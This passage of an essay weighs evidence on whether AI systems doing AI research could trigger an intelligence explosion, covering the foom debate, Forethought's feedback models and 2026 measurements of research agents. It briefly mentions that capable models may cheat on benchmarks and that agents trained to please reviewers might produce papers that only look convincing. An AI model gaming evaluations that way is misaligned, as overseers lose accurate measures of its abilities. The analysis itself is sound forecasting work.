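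These results contradict the broader claim that AI needs an exact simulator to surpass experts. In the study's text conversations, the AI did better than every group of experts it faced. The results are weaker evidence about search itself, because the models won mainly by writing more. They also don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the human persuaders couldn't use AI during the conversations.

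### More research for each advance

Contests with experts measure one task at a time. Another way to test the claim is to ask how much work a whole field needs for each advance. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb described a field's rate of improvement $g$ as

$$g=\alpha S,$$

where $S$ is the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and wages, and $\alpha$ is how much each contributes. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen to about an eighteenth, halving roughly every ten years.

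The decline is steeper for medicines. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold.

Slow trials could have contributed to both trends. A batch of chips takes months to make, and a drug takes years to test. Slowness explains why output is low, but trials could explain why it keeps falling only if they were becoming slower or more expensive, or if each advance required more of them.

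Both have probably happened in medicine. Regulators now demand more evidence than they did in 1950, which makes trials longer and larger. A new drug must also improve on the good drugs doctors already prescribe, many of which are now cheap. Researchers may have found the easiest drugs first. Scannell and colleagues add that companies sometimes wasted money.

The decline continued even though laboratory work became cheaper. Scannell and colleagues estimate that new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year by the end of the 1990s. One reason may be that laboratory tests poorly predict what happens in patients. Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well a drug works. If drug quality follows a bell curve, the candidate with the best score out of 1,000 will on average be 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical one. Testing 10,000 candidates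 raises this to 1.93, while testing 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 1.94. A modest improvement in the checker, here the laboratory test, helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. This supports the claim about checkers more than the claim about cheap trials.

Computer chips are a poor example of a field held back by slow trials. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, so it grew by a factor of about three million. Few fields have improved so fast, even among those that can run trials in a simulator.

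Chess also shows that each advance can take more and more work even in a field where trials are fast and exact. In the history that Neil Thompson and colleagues compiled, chess programs' ratings rose fairly steadily over 62 years, while computing power grew nearly 500-million-fold. Slow trials and regulation don't explain this. As programs improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to find, and the same may be true of chips and drugs.

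## The argument over how fast AI research itself can go

If each advance in a field takes more work than the last, progress depends on how quickly the field can add researchers. Raising and training a scientist takes decades, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle. If AI systems can do AI research, the field might therefore speed up in a way that chip design and medicine could not. How fast it could go depends partly on whether its trials are more like quick games of chess or slow laboratory experiments.

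### Part chess, part laboratory

Some AI research is a lot like chess. Suppose a programmer wants to speed up the code that trains a model. A computer can time each new version and check that its results are still correct, perhaps within minutes. Other AI research is more like testing a drug. To find out whether a new design for a language model works at full size, a company may have to train the model for months in a large data centre. It then has to judge the model with benchmarks, which a capable model may be able to cheat on. Trials with small models are cheaper, but an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one.

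Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with the parts of AI research that are cheap to check, such as reducing the running cost of a finished model, and less with choosing a model's basic design. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. Experiments are therefore a large part of the cost of AI research, even though they run entirely on computers.

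In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR similarly calls a benchmark of self-contained, easily checked tasks an early warning sign, because there is a big gap between such tasks and real AI research.

### The exchange after AlphaGo Zero

The argument over how quickly AI could improve is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated it at length with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies.

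In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became superhuman after three days of self-play. It was simpler than its predecessor and came from one laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human. Yudkowsky concluded that abilities could jump even without an AI improving itself.

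Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades, such as those that make computers superhuman at sorting lists and fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, he argued, but most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over all the things people do, and that at past rates human-level AI might be centuries away. He also thought the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, was better evidence than the simplicity of one program for one game.

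Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it. Anyone who relied on the difference between Go and the wider world would have to assume that the world contains facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly, although people learn them from one another.

That assumption is more plausible than Yudkowsky suggests. AlphaGo Zero compressed centuries of learning into three days because it could play millions of games in that time, but a fast-thinking AI can't make a patient recover sooner. Still, he has a good point about anything people have already written down, since a machine can read it all without repeating the original experiments.

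Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. The same basic method has produced systems that prove theorems, forecast events and change people's minds, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that broad ability needs many separate tools. But these systems learned from vast amounts of human writing, the kind of inherited knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, and no company has moved far ahead of all its rivals.

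### Felten's argument from chess ratings

In January 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy. Computing power had grown exponentially for more than 30 years, as had the performance of algorithms, but chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. Felten suggested that the design of better machines might follow the same pattern. If $I$ is a machine's intelligence, it would then grow according to

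$$\frac{dI}{dt}=k\log I,$$

where $k$ is a constant. A machine with an intelligence of a million units would improve only six times as fast as one with ten. Intelligence would keep growing, but barely faster than in a straight line.

Several readers objected that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten discusses an alternative rating he calls ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating. It predicts the same results but compares players by the ratio of their ratings instead of the difference. If ExpElo is $10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the Elo rating, the historical gain of about 50 Elo points a year becomes exponential growth of 33% a year.

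Felten defended Elo as the natural scale because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One reader replied that games only show which player is better, so any number for the difference is arbitrary. Felten granted this was arguably true of chess, but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures an image-recognition program gets wrong.

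The reader's objection seems right for chess, and Jones's contest between random guessers shows why it matters. A player with ten times as many guesses has ten times the rating on the ExpElo scale, so the returns don't diminish, but the same results look like sharply diminishing returns on the Elo scale. Chess ratings therefore can't show whether AI research will accelerate. A more useful measure would be how much sooner the next improvement arrives when better AI does the research, because time doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale.

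Felten also noted that chess has a ceiling. By his rough calculation, a player who makes 50 moves a game and errs on 1% of them will play half of all games without an error, and will draw those games against a perfect opponent. That gives the player at least 25% of the points, so the perfect opponent's rating can be only about 200 points higher. Chess ratings must therefore level off eventually, however much computing power grows. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling just above human ability in AI research.

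### Limits on what intelligence can speed up

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered a wider range of limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". He listed five constraints: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. An experiment on living cells takes time no matter who designs it, and a brilliant physicist still needs measurements from a particle accelerator.

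Amodei thought that AI would gradually overcome many of these constraints, for example by designing faster experiments. He predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speedup, far less than the difference in speed between a computer and a laboratory would suggest.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton expect AI to increasingly learn from its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data will no longer be enough, because a system that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. They want agents to act over long periods and learn from measured consequences, such as a student's exam results or a person's heart rate. AlphaProof, which learned largely from its own attempts, is one of their main examples.

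Learning from real-world experience would let AI learn about fields that have no simulator, but it would have to wait for real-world results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this, and suggest that the time physical experience takes may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. If an agent adjusts a lesson and waits for the exam, each trial takes weeks, so the agent would need to teach many students at once to learn quickly.

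In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exponential growth in the number of AI papers does not show that new ideas are replacing old ones any faster. In their view, researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, neglecting neural networks for decades and then concentrating on one design, the transformer. They think AI could help researchers avoid this, but they expect its role in AI research to grow gradually because AI development already depends heavily on AI tools.

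Their warning about crowding is serious because many copies of one model may also favour the same ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction and repetition will increase as companies use more agents and computing power, so that progress looks more linear than exponential. But companies may find ways to make their agents explore more widely.

Most of Amodei's constraints are weaker for AI research than for medicine. Like the simulation problems Lee describes, they matter most where a computer can't reproduce the outside world. An AI researcher rarely has to wait for patients or cell cultures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems could do all the research themselves, the pace would depend on the available computing power and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

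### A model of software that improves itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple version of this feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. Better software would let the same hardware run more AI researchers, who could improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

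Suppose the hardware can run one AI researcher at first, and each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the hardware can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need:

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | If each needs 3 times as many papers | If each needs 1.5 times as many papers |
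|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the middle column, progress slows, which Forethought calls a fizzle. In the last column, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. If this pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but efficiency could rise a great deal first.

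Forethought summarises the balance in one number, $r$, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes

$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. At $r=1$, the pace stays constant. At $r=0.7$, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and at $r=3$ it takes 37% less time. Even a fizzle could be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

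To estimate $r$, Forethought uses past human research, mostly from studies by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles by computer (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The estimates are rough. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought gives the other fields less weight because they are less relevant to leading AI systems. Still, chess has the lowest central estimate, below the level needed for acceleration, even though its trials take few resources and its results are clear. Favourable conditions for search therefore don't guarantee that a field can speed itself up, because good ideas may run out faster than better programs can find them.

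For AI as a whole, Forethought suggests an $r$ of 1 to 4. This is higher than the image-recognition estimate because it includes new abilities and improvements made after the main training, each of which might double the figure. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range allows for progress fizzling out as well as for an explosion. Forethought thinks an explosion is reasonably likely but isn't confident.

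Training time is another obstacle. If each new AI system takes months to train, its improvements can't help design the next one until training ends. Forethought replies that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train a system in a third of the time with the equivalent of ten times as much computing.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can't become infinite by a particular date unless the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. This corrects the toy model's most extreme prediction, but progress could still be fast. Suppose every trip takes three months, and the first four bring gains of 10-fold, 100-fold, 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. AI would be ten billion times better after a year. Such rapidly growing gains may be impossible, but a fixed loop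 time alone doesn't rule them out.

### Ten thousand ideas and a hundred experiments

Suppose a company has only enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and its researchers think of 100 ideas a month and test them all. If the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve, the best idea each month will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one.

Now AI generates 10,000 ideas a month of the same average quality, but the company can still test only 100. If it chooses those at random, it gains nothing. If the AI can judge ideas before testing them, the company can test the most promising 1%. The table assumes that the experiments measure quality perfectly:

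| Correlation between the AI's judgement and true quality | Best idea among the 100 tested |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 standard deviations above average |
| 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the company does as well as if it had tested about 3,000 ideas picked at random. A fixed experiment budget is therefore much less of an obstacle if the AI has good judgement. The extra 9,900 ideas are useless if the AI has no judgement, and worth much less if most of them are variations on the same few ideas.

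Forethought lists several other ways to do more with the same hardware. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on methods that need little computing. They could also predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run 200 experiments of the same kind instead of 100.

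That last gain disappears if the experiments have to grow along with the best models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in AI have worked better at larger scales. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing used for training. Better algorithms help until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, further ideas are worth nothing until the company gets more computing power. Real AI development is probably less extreme, but if it is at all similar, estimates based on a period of growing computing power will be too optimistic about what software can do alone.

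In practice, hardware won't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the company's computing grew at the same rate, after a year it could run 330 experiments a month. That is still a much smaller increase than a hundredfold increase in ideas.

### What researchers measured in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to measure parts of it. Most of the strongest results come from a company that sells the systems:

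| What was measured | Result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Closing a performance gap in a safety problem | AI agents 97%, two people 23% | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Researchers' output with AI, compared with none | About 4-fold | Anthropic employees' own estimates |
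| Answering open-ended research questions | Both papers rejected | Outside researchers |
| Strength of the feedback loop | About 9% more research effort per point of capability, with 15% needed | Outside researchers, using Anthropic's 4-fold estimate |

In the first test, Anthropic asks each new model to make working code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Models' results on this test improved greatly over one year. Each trial takes few resources and produces a clear score, as search requires.

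However, the 52-fold figure doesn't mean that AI research goes 52 times faster, and Anthropic warns that it isn't a real-world training speedup either. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. As with software releases, speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole much less. The comparison with one skilled researcher's working day also doesn't show how well the best experts would do with more time.

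The safety problem was more open-ended. Anthropic's agents had to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and they proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

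Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were improving, but the 64% doesn't show that they had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had selected moments when the researchers made mistakes.

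In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole project without a ready-made score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

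The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

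More feedback didn't solve the problem. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found, but the agents mostly added caveats when they needed to redesign the research. The reviewers worked reasonably well as checkers, but the agents failed to propose anything better. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

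Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had already argued that AI progress would be gradual. These biases could matter in a close case, but the scores were very low. A more important limitation is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had worked for months, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a publishable paper, but not whether people with the same deadline would have done better.

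Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary peer review partly because it is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A company that trained AI researchers to satisfy such reviewers would reward a good deal of luck, and perhaps papers that only look convincing.

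The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear, because agents did very well when someone had defined the goal and a computer could measure progress, and badly when they had to decide what would count as progress. Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends, but argues that most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If so, AI could greatly accelerate research before it learns to choose good questions. But people would still have to direct and review the work, and Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

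### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research had begun to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a model gains one point on this index. That should make research somewhat more productive, which leads to better algorithms and then to a further gain in capability. The acceleration sustains itself if the further gain is more than one point, or

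$$r\times e\times6.5>1.$$

Again, $r$ is the return to research, and $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. With that value, the loop requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

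They estimate the actual increase from Anthropic's survey. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made no difference to research output at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, each point raised output by $4^{1/16}-1$, or 9%. At that rate, each extra point leads to a further gain of only 0.56 points, and the feedback dies out. For each point to lead to another full point, AI would have had to increase research output about 12-fold over the same period.

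The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the median estimate in a poll of 130 Anthropic employees, and the company itself expects the true gain to have been lower. It also measures people's output on their own projects, while research progress depends on computing for experiments too. On the other hand, algorithmic efficiency may be growing faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that include every stage of training, one of 3.5-fold a year and one of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still tripled each year, $r$ would be about 2.1. The answer changes a lot with these assumptions:

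| Increase in research output over 16 points | Further gain per point if efficiency triples each year | Further gain per point if efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and it is probably too favourable because it accepts the employees' estimate in full and uses the higher of the two efficiency estimates. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower $r$. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The evidence therefore narrowly favours the conclusion that the loop was not yet strong enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

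The loop can also strengthen or weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think that newer models add more to research per point than older ones did, which would push the loop towards the threshold. The loop would weaken if AI used up the easy improvements or if experiments ran short of computing power. The acceleration might also stay narrow, with rapid progress in programming and mathematics and much slower progress on tasks that are harder to check.

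AI companies could reduce much of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would show how far one can replace the other. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.
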